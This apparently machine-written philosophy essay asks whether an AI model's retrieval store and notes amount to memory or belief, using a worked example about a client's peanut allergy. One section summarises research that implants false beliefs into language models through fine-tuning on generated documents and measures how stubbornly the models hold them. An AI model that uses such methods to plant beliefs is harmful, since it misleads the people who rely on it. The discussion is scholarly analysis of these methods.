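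Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory, which he published in 2016, drops the causal requirement. As Openshaw, in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, describes it, a person is remembering if and only if

- she has a representation of an event;
- a properly functioning, and therefore reliable, system for constructing such representations produced it;
- the system was aiming to represent an event in her personal past.

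Michaelian thinks that the system that produces memories also imagines future events and alternatives to past ones. Future events can't have left traces, so the system must be able to construct an event without a trace of it. When we remember, it often uses traces of the event, but it doesn't have to. He also argues that causal theorists who let memories include some new content have no good way to set a minimum for how much must come from the original experience. The share might be 60%, 5% or zero, and he sees no reason why the drop to zero should turn a memory into something else.

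An assistant that pastes its log into a reply fits the simulation theory badly, because it isn't constructing anything. It fits better if it retrieves half the log, a calendar entry and the note that Ortiz prefers to meet over lunch, then writes an account of the session from these fragments and its general knowledge. The same model, with the same store, can also plan Ortiz's next lunch or work out what would have happened if nobody had mentioned peanuts. This is quite close to Michaelian's picture, in which one system represents past, future and merely possible events.

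Lee's question determines what the system is trying to do. If Lee had asked for a short story about planning a lunch, the model might have produced the same sentences, but it wouldn't have been remembering.

Reliability is harder to pin down. Suppose the assistant answers many questions about past sessions. Let r be the share of questions for which it retrieves a relevant record, a its accuracy when it has one, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is

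ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose the search finds the right record with probability r = 0.9, and the assistant answers correctly with probability a = 0.95 when it does and b = 0.1 when it finds nothing (all invented values). The assistant would then be right 86.5% of the time, which seems fairly reliable. If r fell to 0.5, it would be right 52.5% of the time. So the same model with the same logs could be reliable or unreliable, depending on the search. If the assistant declined to answer whenever it found nothing, 95% of the answers it gave would be correct in both cases.

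Suppose the agent finds nothing about the March session but guesses correctly that they chose noodles. Whether the simulation theory counts the guess as a memory depends on which process we measure. The system as a whole is right 86.5% of the time, which would make the guess a memory, but when it composes an answer without any records, it is right 10% of the time, which would not. Reliabilist theories of knowledge have long had a similar problem. The narrower process seems the better choice here, because Lee wants to know whether to trust this particular answer.

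Even with the narrower process, the simulation theory and the causal theory give different answers in some cases. Suppose the assistant's log is lost, but Lee saved accurate minutes of the same session in the store, and the assistant composes its account from those. Its method is reliable, the account is correct, and the event is in its own past, so Michaelian should say that the assistant remembers the session. Martin and Deutscher would say that it has relearned what happened from Lee. Their answer seems to fit how people use the word "remember". If Dana had forgotten the meeting and read Lee's minutes, nobody would say that she remembered it, however accurately she described it afterwards.

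Michaelian has since gone further. Openshaw quotes him as seeing "no deep difference" between remembering his own arrival in Grenoble in 2015 and imagining Napoleon's arrival there in 1815. If that is right, an agent with a good history archive could also remember Napoleon's arrival.

### Is external memory a kind of memory?

Michaelian's earlier argument about notebooks, in *Is external memory memory?* (2012), is less favourable to agents. Michaelian points out that only one of the four conditions Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook, constant access, is compatible with how human memory works. Human memory stores information because it seems relevant, whether or not the person believed it. At any given time, much of what it stores can't be retrieved. People judge whether what comes to mind is likely to be true, partly from how detailed it is and how easily it came, instead of endorsing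 it automatically.

Michaelian shows that loosening the conditions would still admit Otto's notebook, but he thinks the looser set also misses what memory is for. A notebook's function is to keep information unchanged, while human memory constructs useful representations and preserves information only as a means to that. People who study the words "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas" often remember seeing "sleep" as well, a mistake that a written list prevents. But Otto will have trouble finding the right entry among many that are outdated or disconnected. Michaelian concludes that external memory is not a kind of memory, just as fool's gold is not a kind of gold.

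He doesn't think this refutes the extended mind thesis. Under the parity principle, Otto's notebook could still be part of Otto's mind, but with a function other than remembering.

Michaelian limits his conclusion to the external memories that existed when he wrote, and some agent stores have since become less like notebooks. Entries in Smallville fade with disuse, and Michaelian cites research suggesting that what people forget also depends on how often and how recently they have retrieved it. A-MEM revises old notes, somewhat as human memories can change after recall. But developers mostly add these features to keep the store accurate and easy to search, which is still preservation. The model is the part of an agent that constructs, so the argument still applies to the store alone but is much weaker against the store and the model together.

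Loader (2013) objects in *Is my memory an extended notebook?* that the story of Otto makes even Inga's memory look like a notebook, and suggests that treating remembering as a type of action might be better. For an agent, the question would then be whether the assistant remembers when it answers Lee, not whether its log is a memory.

### Minimal traces and three questions about memory

Some causal theorists accept that people reconstruct the past but still hold that remembering requires a trace. On Markus Werning's view, trace minimalism, the trace links a recollection to a particular event without storing a representation of what happened. He holds that the mind rebuilds the content when the person recalls the event.

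A session log is full of content, which makes it nearly the opposite of a minimal trace. An entry containing only a session number would be closer. The assistant would know which session Lee meant, but would have to infer the rest from its other notes and from how such sessions usually go. It might do well if Lee's lunches were all alike, but it would probably miss the one unusual thing about the March lunch.

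Werning argues that only causal links to past events can explain why memory is reliable. Openshaw agrees with Andonovski's reply that memory in general may depend on such links even if some individual memories do not. For example, nearly all of the assistant's correct answers about past sessions may depend on records, which would explain its reliability, even if an occasional correct answer does not.

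Openshaw thinks much of the dispute between theories of remembering arises because they answer three different questions. The simulation theory mainly explains when the psychological process of remembering occurs at all. Causal theories mainly explain what makes someone's recollection be about one particular event, and epistemic theories explain when a person remembers that event accurately.

This division is useful for agents. Suppose the assistant describes "the lunch we planned with Ortiz" using the food from the March log and the guest list from a May log. A developer can establish that it composed the account in its usual way, and can check each detail. But it's unclear which session the account is about, and so which log to check the account as a whole against. Openshaw compares an accurate description that has no causal link to any event with *The Hobbit*. Finding a planet that happened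 to match Middle-earth wouldn't make the book a true report about that planet.

Openshaw doesn't claim to settle every dispute, and the division doesn't settle the case of Lee's minutes. Martin and Deutscher hold that remembering requires a causal connection, and Michaelian denies this, so they disagree on the first question too.

### Accurate recall, misremembering and confabulation

The theories also classify errors differently. Sarah Robins, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, asks whether a representation is accurate and whether the person retained information from the event. People who misremember and people who confabulate both get the event wrong, but only those who misremember have retained information from it. Michaelian uses reliability as a criterion instead of retention.

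The table applies both schemes to the assistant's answer to Lee. It assumes that reading a log can count as retaining information, and that the assistant is reliable when it has a relevant record and unreliable when it doesn't.

| What the search returned | The assistant's answer | Robins | Michaelian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March log | Ortiz can't eat peanuts, so we chose noodles | Remembering | Remembering |
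| The March log | Ortiz can't eat shellfish, so we chose noodles | Misremembering | Misremembering |
| Nothing relevant | Ortiz asked for pizza | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Nothing relevant | We chose noodles (a lucky guess) | None of the three | Accurate confabulation |

In the second row, the assistant has confused Ortiz with Chen, but the noodles do come from the log. The classifications in the last two rows assume that a separate process produces answers without records. If one generally reliable system produced answers both with and without records, Michaelian would have to call the pizza answer misremembering and the lucky guess remembering. That would not help a developer, because fixing the error in the second row requires a better reading of the log, while fixing the one in the third requires a better search or an assistant that admits it found nothing.

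The assistant can also confabulate when the right log is in the store but the search misses it. Michaelian and Robins describe a similar case, in which Roger is hypnotised at a magic show and, as a result, can be put into a highly suggestible state. While he is in that state, his friend Lane tells him about the show, and he accepts what Lane says. Roger may still have a memory trace of the show, but it plays no part in producing his account, so he isn't remembering.

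Lee can't tell from reading the assistant's answer which row the answer belongs to. It might be just as hard to find out with a person, but an agent's scaffold can record what the search returned.

### Does remembering an event require consciousness?

Many philosophers and psychologists think that remembering an event involves what Endel Tulving called autonoetic consciousness, which is roughly the feeling of travelling back in time to re-experience the event. Stanley Klein argues that this feeling is essential to episodic memory. He and Shaun Nichols studied a patient, RB, who could retrieve information from his past experiences but had no sense that the memories were his own. On Klein's view, RB wasn't really remembering, and if the assistant isn't conscious, it doesn't remember the March session either, however good its log is.

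Michaelian replies that RB's episodic memory seems to have been intact, so the feeling can't be strictly necessary. Martin and Deutscher's painter, who doesn't realise that his scene comes from his childhood, also seems to remember without it. But both men were conscious during the original events and lacked the feeling only later, so their cases don't show that the assistant can remember a session it may never have experienced. Martin and Deutscher's third condition requires a past experience. If a conversation in a context window isn't one, the assistant fails their test in March, before it retrieves anything.

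Even if the assistant can't remember events, it might still remember facts about them. The woman who knows about the CN Tower from her parents can remember those facts without feeling that she is back there. Similarly, the assistant could remember that it once suggested satay to Lee, if its use of the note and the log meets the conditions for remembering facts. Researchers who study animals have faced a similar problem, since they can't tell what an animal's recollections feel like. Some use the term "episodic-like memory" for the ability to recall what happened, where and when, without claiming that any feeling goes with it. A dated log gives an agent much of this ability.

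Some researchers suggest that the feeling also helps people tell whether they are remembering or imagining, and take responsibility for what they claim about the past. An assistant would need another way to do this, such as keeping track of which details came from the log, which from other notes and which from the model's general knowledge. It could then tell Lee, "According to my log for 3 March, we chose noodles, and I'm guessing that we booked a table." Lee could check the first part against the log and the second with the restaurant.

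## Would training the model on its records turn them into memories or beliefs?

The peanut note is outside the model, which is why the assistant can fail to retrieve it when ordering satay. A developer could try to solve this by fine-tuning the model on the agent's notes, which means continuing its training on them to get the information into its weights. The assistant might then know about Ortiz's allergy even with its store switched off, much as Dana knows about it without a notebook. Human brains seem to do something similar when they move information from a system that learns quickly to one that learns slowly.

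### Two learning systems in the brain

In 1957, Scoville and Milner reported on HM, a patient who had lost large parts of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in an operation. HM had great trouble remembering anything that happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this pattern by proposing that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampal system stores a new experience quickly. Later it reinstates the experience in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each reinstatement slightly changes the connections there. Old memories survive damage to the hippocampus because these small changes have added up.

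In two studies, rats that suffered hippocampal damage within a day of learning something performed no better than chance when tested later, while rats that suffered it after a longer delay did much better. McClelland and colleagues therefore reject the simpler explanation that the brain makes two copies of each memory, one that fades quickly and one that lasts, because a longer delay couldn't have helped if both copies only faded.

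*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes evidence of how the transfer happens. While a rodent rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus repeat the firing sequences of recent experiences about 20 times faster than they first occurred. Disrupting the brain activity that carries this replay impairs the transfer in rats. Replay favours places where the animal found a reward, and it can join parts of different routes into a shortcut the animal has never taken.

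### Catastrophic interference

Kumaran and colleagues use the example of meeting a lion at a watering hole. One such meeting should be enough to teach an animal to avoid the place. But if a neural network makes large changes to its connections to fit one event, it can damage what it has already learned about less threatening animals, because the same connections store both. Researchers call this catastrophic interference.

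A very small network is enough to show the problem. Suppose it scores clients for peanut allergy, where 1 means allergic and 0 means not allergic. It has one weight for being a client and another for being Ortiz:

score = w₁ · c + w₂ · z

Here c is 1 for both Ortiz and Chen, while z is 1 for Ortiz and 0 for Chen. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input, so any correction for Ortiz changes both weights equally. The table shows the results of training the network on one client at a time until that client's score is right.

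| Step | w₁ (client) | w₂ (Ortiz) | Ortiz's score (should be 1) | Chen's score (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train on Ortiz | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Train on Chen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Train on Ortiz | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Train on Chen | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first step teaches the network about Ortiz but spoils its correct answer about Chen. Alternating between Ortiz and Chen cuts the remaining error in half each round, and after seven rounds Ortiz's score is above 0.99 and Chen's is 0. According to the theory, replay protects old knowledge similarly, by mixing new experiences with others so that the neocortex can find connections that work for all of them. This takes time, so the brain also needs somewhere to store the memory of the lion in the meantime.

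### How well does the comparison fit an agent?

Jia and colleagues compare a model's weights to the neocortex and a retrieval store to the hippocampus. The comparison is right about speed, since a scaffold can save a note after one conversation without changing the weights. It also fits HM, who kept his old knowledge and abilities but could add very little to them, rather like an agent without a store.

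But in the theory, the hippocampus also trains the neocortex. The office assistant never replays its notes to train its model, so after ten years the weights would contain no more about Ortiz than on the first day. Hu and colleagues count memory held in the weights as one of three main forms of agent memory, but when they describe how a store changes over time, they use "consolidation" to mean merging redundant entries, which doesn't change the model.

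Recall also works differently in a brain than in a retrieval store. The hippocampus links the parts of an event, so seeing a watering hole again can bring back the memory of a lion seen there. This process, called pattern completion, brings back activity in the neocortex, whereas a store returns text that the model then has to interpret.

The assistant might do better with records that were more like episodes. If the scaffold kept the full log of the March session, it would include Ortiz, lunch, satay and the allergy together. An order of satay for a lunch with Ortiz would resemble much of that log, so the search might well return it, along with the allergy. The short note recorded the allergy but left out the details that would have served as cues. Systems that extract separate facts from conversations may often lose such cues.

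The hippocampus also gives similar experiences distinct patterns of activity, which helps keep them apart. An embedding model instead gives similar notes similar vectors, so a question about Ortiz's allergies also brings up Chen's. In this respect the store's index is more like the neocortex, where related things have overlapping patterns.

### The reversal curse

Whether training would turn the note into a belief depends on what a model can do with information in its weights. In an early study, models often failed to reverse facts they had learned in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could name the person described 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could,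 and it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. It could easily reverse a sentence in its context window, though.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse remains even after training on trillions of tokens, since most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Adding reversed text to the training data reduced the problem.

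Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, directly compared training a model on information with putting the same information in its context window. They used facts about the invented celebrities and tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when the text was in its context window, and almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on some other tests. When the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge about categories and their properties, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because related facts supported the same answers.

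Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close most of the gap. They had a model read the training texts and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, then added these to the training data. In many cases the fine-tuned model did better than one with the original texts in its context. A developer who wanted to train the assistant on the peanut note could do the same, adding sentences such as "One client who can't eat peanuts is Ortiz" and "Don't order satay for Ortiz". But a person or a model would have to work out in advance which conclusions might matter.

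Getting the reversed answer right doesn't show that a model has one unified piece of information. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two training methods that reduce the reversal curse. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. The other, for models that normally predict the next word, shows the model a copy of the sentence with words hidden and then trains it to produce the whole sentence. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions.

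| Test | Filling in hidden words | Hidden copy, then full sentence | Either method, if training never hides the first name or term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models learned to produce a name from a description only when their training had required them to produce names. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two patterns of activity were far apart, and a simple classifier found no distinctive link between them. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, one for each direction. The classifier could have missed a more complicated link, and the models were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that information becomes unified just by entering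 the weights.

Elga and Rayo's Jack has the same problem with his neighbour's name and apartment number. If the peanut note isn't a belief because only some cues bring it out, then much of what a model has learned in training isn't belief either. The note even has an advantage over trained knowledge here, since a similarity search should find it from either "What can't Ortiz eat?" or "Which clients can't eat peanuts?", both of which resemble it.

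### Learning something before it is needed

In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water there. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Most of an assistant's notes also have no use when it makes them. For example, it learns about the allergy when nobody is ordering satay.

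Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that the reversal curse is one example of a more general failure to learn in this way. In their clearest test, a model learned 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. The training data also included coded messages, but for some codebooks the messages never used certain symbols. The model could recite the translations for those symbols and could use them when the codebook was in its context window, but it almost always failed when it had to use them from training alone.

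Retrieval largely solved the problem. When the researchers gave another version of the model several old documents with each task, at least one of them relevant, it did very well on the same test. Retrieval also helped agents in a maze task inspired by the rats reach objects they had often passed but never had to find, though the agents still failed often.

This is good evidence that a store can support uses of information that training doesn't, but only if the system retrieves the right entry. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left out the problem of finding that entry by choosing the documents themselves, but it is the whole problem with the satay order. The models also needed training examples that taught them to use the documents in their context. Without those examples, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12% on a test of reversals and about 6% on the codebooks.

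Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models mostly apply what they learned in training when the task cues it, explicitly or by association. A trained-in fact may therefore need a cue, just as a note does. A model trained on Ortiz's allergy has a good chance of recalling it when asked to order satay, because satay is strongly associated with peanuts. A request to order "the same dessert as last year" would be a much weaker cue.

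### How deeply do models believe implanted facts?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training produces belief. The researchers, working mostly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, implanted 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. They used three methods. The first put a persuasive text in the model's instructions. The second, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights directly. The third fine-tuned the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that a language model had written as if the claim were true.

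They measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for known truths. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, not 350°F. The model might have to write software for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, and later defend its view against another model over four turns of debate.

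Direct editing did badly throughout. Instructions and fine-tuning each got models to use all but the most absurd claims in related tasks. When challenged, models that had only read a claim in their instructions often gave it up, while fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their critic. But the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems and then identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. This makes the model a good candidate for Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

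The internal evidence is less clear. Ordinary probes classed most of the claims implanted by instructions or fine-tuning as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to find any feature that distinguished the false claims, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, because the invented documents had unusual features, such as more words expressing surprise.

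The smart oven task is much like the satay order, because both depend on a fact that nobody mentions. Ortiz's allergy is easy to implant because it is plausible and contradicts nothing the model already knows, so fine-tuning might well stop the assistant from ordering him satay. But models with the claim in their instructions also did well on such tasks. A line about Ortiz at the top of a memory file that the scaffold always loads would probably work too, and it wouldn't require 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the method worked, so training on one short note, or a few paraphrases of it, would probably achieve much less.

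Resistance to challenge makes a belief deeper by the researchers' measure, but not always better to have. In these experiments the critics were right, and a model that heard their good arguments against 450°F should have stopped defending it. People also hold on to beliefs they should give up, so this stubbornness doesn't count against calling the trained-in claim a belief.

### What the assistant would gain and lose

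If the training worked, the model alone would have something like a standing belief about Ortiz. This would settle the question for people who think the model is the only believer and the store is just a document it reads. The fact would be in the weights even in the weeks when nobody mentioned Ortiz, and the model could combine it with other facts learned in training, though less flexibly than if it were in the context window.

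The assistant would probably lose track of where the fact came from. Training changes the weights to make certain text more likely, without recording which document changed which weight. The model could also learn "Ortiz mentioned his allergy by phone in March", but it would have no better record of where that fact came from. If the developer used thousands of invented documents, the model might cite a medical report that nobody wrote. Before training, the assistant could at least say that the fact was in its notes, but it couldn't do so afterwards, because the notes would be gone.

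Corrections would also be harder. If a test showed that Ortiz had no allergy, anyone with access to the store could change one line. The weights have no such line, and the poor results with AlphaEdit suggest that editing them directly might change one consequence of the fact and leave others in place. AlphaEdit may do better with one simple fact, since the researchers used it to implant detailed stories. Deleting the original note wouldn't change the weights. If the developer kept the store and updated only the note, the assistant could say that Ortiz can eat peanuts when it retrieved the note, and refuse to order him satay when it didn't.

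Training can also affect unrelated answers. When Slocum and colleagues left out the web pages and a tag that marked the invented documents, their models tended to bring up the implanted claim in reply to unrelated questions. The web pages seem to have worked somewhat like interleaved replay, by giving the model other things to learn at the same time.

Whether training would give the assistant memories is a separate question. If the developer trained the model on the log of the March session and it could then describe the session unaided, its weights would contain something like a memory trace. But a copy of the model that had no part in the session would gain the same trace from the same training. The training is like memorizing a diary if the store is outside the agent, but if the store is part of the agent, it is more like replay, in which a brain trains one of its parts on the records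 of another. The model's freely written additions wouldn't rule out the comparison with replay, since replay also produces routes that the animal never took. However, 40,000 invented documents about one lunch would be a poor basis for remembering what happened there.

### Beliefs that still depend on the hippocampus

If the assistant could believe in the allergy only after the information reached its weights, the same rule would exclude many human beliefs. McClelland and colleagues include facts, as well as events, among the memories that at first depend on the hippocampal system, and people with damage to it have difficulty learning new facts. In some severe cases, damage has affected memories going back 15 years or more.

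Dana heard about Ortiz's allergy in March. By June she might still need her hippocampus to recall it, and might lose the memory if her hippocampus were injured, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't believe it yet. If beliefs had to be in the neocortex, she would come to believe that Ortiz has the allergy gradually over months or years, while saying and doing the same things throughout. She would also come to believe unsurprising news sooner than surprising news, even if she accepted both immediately, because Kumaran and colleagues report that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what a person already knows.

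So being in a fast, separate system doesn't by itself show that an entry isn't a belief. A critic can still point to other differences between the store and a hippocampus. Dana's hippocampus helps reactivate what she learned, while the model reads a sentence as if for the first time. Her memory would also usually warn her when someone ordered satay for Ortiz. Both objections are about how well the entry reaches the rest of the agent, and a better search could answer at least the second without any training.

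Not everything in the slow system is a belief, either. Patients with hippocampal damage can learn to trace a figure seen in a mirror. After studying strings of letters that follow an artificial grammar, they can also judge which new strings fit it as well as people without the damage can. Few people would say that these patients believe the rules of the grammar, though they have plainly learned something, just as Stich denies that ordinary speakers believe the rules of English. A model's weights contain much learning of this kind, so a developer who has trained the peanut note into them still has to check what the assistant does with it when someone orders lunch.

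## Who holds the belief when the model is replaced or the store is shared?

Dana has believed since March that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts, and it is clear who held that belief because Dana was there throughout. If the peanut note is a standing belief, something must also have held it during the weeks when nobody mentioned Ortiz. In those weeks the developer may have replaced the model, moved it to other computers or connected more agents to the same store. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the term "individuation problem" for the question of which processes belong to the same mind. They point out that the problem arises even for someone who regards the minds of language models as a useful fiction.

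### Five possible holders

The weights last for as long as the company keeps the model. But Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that a model is what we talk to: it is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations for any single set of beliefs to fit it. For the peanut note, the lack of change is enough to rule out the weights as the holder of the belief. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) treats this lack of change as a threat to an agent's continuity. The same weights may also serve thousands of companies, one of which may have a note about another Ortiz, who eats peanuts every day.

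Many philosophers take a running instance to be a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. They prefer this to identifying the instance with a particular piece of hardware, because one chip may process many customers' conversations at once, and successive turns of one conversation may go to different data centres. A thread, in Chalmers's sense, is a chain of instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before. A character is the person-like thing that a model plays, such as the helpful assistant developers train it to be.

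The remaining candidate is the whole system of model, scaffold and store. Foster defines an agent similarly, as a combination of goals, something that generates courses of action, a memory and an interface to the outside world. By his definition, a language model without a memory isn't an agent. Of the five candidates, only the whole system both clearly changed when the assistant saved the note and lasted until June.

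### Does anyone persist through a conversation?

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities bound to threads of conversational memory, and that these have at least quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025) quotes his definition of a thread in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*: one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context, and a thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. Chalmers prefers threads to virtual instances because a product can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

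*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though servers around the world take turns running it. The comparison works better for the peanut note than for a believer, because a cart lasts only as a record of its contents, and nobody thinks it has beliefs about them.

Under Chalmers's definition, a thread ends when its conversation ends, so the March thread never reached June. He describes succession as roughly a memory relation, which suggests a looser definition under which a June session would succeed a March session if it received any note saved in that session. Sessions would then form something more like a web than a thread, because one session can draw on notes from January, March and May, and one note can reach a hundred later sessions. The satay session could also count as a successor to the March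 session just because it retrieved the restaurant's delivery times, even if it retrieved nothing about the allergy.

Congdon points out that a developer could switch models after every token. He expects the text would still be coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. A thread that brief could not have a standing belief.

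Jonathan Birch denies that any minded entity persists through a conversation with an AI. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and that only the text connects one step to the next. He calls the impression of a lasting partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". His argument is about single conversations, but it applies even more strongly to a store, because a later turn in a conversation has the whole transcript as input, while a session in June might have only one sentence from March, and only if the search retrieves it.

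Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than text connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it saves intermediate results in the KV cache and uses them for every later token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a Qwen model had come to talk as if it were conscious. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then altered the cached results for its earlier replies, without changing the text of the conversation, and it called itself a language model all ten times.

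They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it is good evidence that the cache carries something of the character from one turn to the next. That evidence doesn't apply to the peanut note, because the scaffold kept a sentence rather than the cache when the March session ended.

### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026) answer Birch differently in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They think the character's mind arises in the exchange between model and user, whereas Birch looks for it inside the model. They borrow Dennett's idea of a real pattern, roughly a regularity that lets people predict something well without describing it in full physical detail. On this view, if the best way to predict a conversation is to ascribe beliefs and desires to the character, the character has them.

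Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because two castaways guessing what Wilson thought would have no way to check their guesses and no reason to agree. People can check a guess about whether an assistant will refuse a request by making the request.

Keeling and Street also argue that a character can be psychologically continuous, meaning that its later mental states depend on its earlier ones in the right way. For example, if a user scolds an assistant for being condescending, it may be quick to apologise throughout the rest of the conversation. The replies can come from different computers, or even different models, as long as each replacement can continue the character. They compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

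Birch compares the handover between instances to one doctor taking over from another. Keeling and Street agree that clinical notes wouldn't make two doctors psychologically continuous. But they say two instances of the same model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and habits.

That reply works for a single conversation, where the new instance gets the same weights and the full transcript. The June session has the same weights as the March session but hardly any of its text, so whether the character is continuous from March to June depends on what the search returns. The search finds what Lee told the character in March when someone asks about allergies but not when someone orders satay, so only the answer about allergies depends on it.

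Periods when nobody uses the assistant are a further difficulty for Keeling and Street, who hold that a character is only a potential mind until a conversation brings it out. They would have to say either that the character still exists during these periods because of its past conversations, or that it stops existing and starts again. Their whole argument also depends on interpretivism, which they treat as plausible but do not try to prove.

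### What each candidate implies

We assume here, for the sake of argument, that the peanut note can be a belief. For each candidate, the table shows what would follow in four cases if that candidate held the belief.

| Holder | A new model reads the old store | The same model gets a different store | Fifty agents share one store | Copies of the store diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The believer is gone | The belief remains, but the assistant can't report it | One believer | One believer with contradictory beliefs |
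| Virtual instance | A new believer, as in every session | The belief lasts only while the conversation contains the fact | One believer for each session that has the note in view | Separate believers |
| Thread | The same believer, if the change comes mid-conversation | The belief lasts only while the conversation contains the fact | One believer for each conversation that has included the note | Separate believers |
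| Character | The same believer, if the new model can carry the character on | The same character, without the belief | One believer or fifty, depending on how we count characters | Probably two characters in the end |
| Whole system | The same believer with a new part | The belief is gone, and perhaps the believer too | Fifty overlapping believers or one large one | Two believers with a shared past |

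### Changing the model or the store

Suppose the company replaces the model in May and keeps the store. The note has the same wording as before and still comes from what Lee said in March. The assistant will still answer "peanuts" when someone asks, but its other behaviour may change because the new model may search at different times and with different cues.

If a different model takes over in the middle of a conversation, Beckmann and Butlin think one mind replaces another. The new model can't use the old one's cache, so it has to process the transcript again and build its own. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude began the line, activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside it. A different model that took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", might work toward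 a different rhyme. When the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript.

This dispute matters little when the note is unread. If the upgrade happens overnight, with no session running, there are no internal states about Ortiz to lose. The upgrade could even bring the assistant closer to believing that Ortiz has the allergy, though nobody has told it anything new about Ortiz. If the new model checks dietary needs before every food order, the assistant will stop ordering satay for Ortiz, and a dispositionalist should say that it has gained an important part of the belief.

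Suppose instead that the company keeps the model and connects it to an empty store. The assistant is as polite and capable as before, but it has lost its link to the March conversation and finds no record when someone asks about Ortiz's allergies. Replacing the model left the answer "peanuts" in place, and replacing the store removed it. So if the assistant has this belief, keeping it depends on keeping the store. But the store can't be the believer on its own, since it does nothing until a model reads it.

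It is harder to say whether this is the old assistant with amnesia or a new one. With people, we usually settle such questions by looking at the body. The assistant's familiar manner suggests amnesia, but that manner comes from weights and instructions that many other assistants may share. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests that users can avoid the problem by asking where a product keeps their information, for how long, and under what policy it reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers them. Those are better questions for someone worried about privacy, and they have answers whether or not anything in the product believes or remembers.

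### Fifty agents and one note

Suppose the company now runs fifty agents on the same model and the same store. The note about Ortiz is still one sentence with one history, and only one of the agents took part in the March conversation. The catering agent might search for dietary needs before each order, while the billing agent never has a reason to. If belief depends on access, the catering agent believes that Ortiz is allergic and the billing agent doesn't, even though they share the note.

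In other ways the fifty agents are more like a single believer. If one agent deletes the note, all fifty lose it, whereas Dana's colleagues don't forget about the allergy when she does. And if a manager asks five agents about Ortiz and all five answer "peanuts", their answers count as only one piece of evidence.

The agents could make this mistake themselves. If the store used BeliefMem's scores, four agents could read the note, mention the allergy in their own sessions, and so raise its score from 0.8 to almost 0.99, even though Lee is still the only person who said it.

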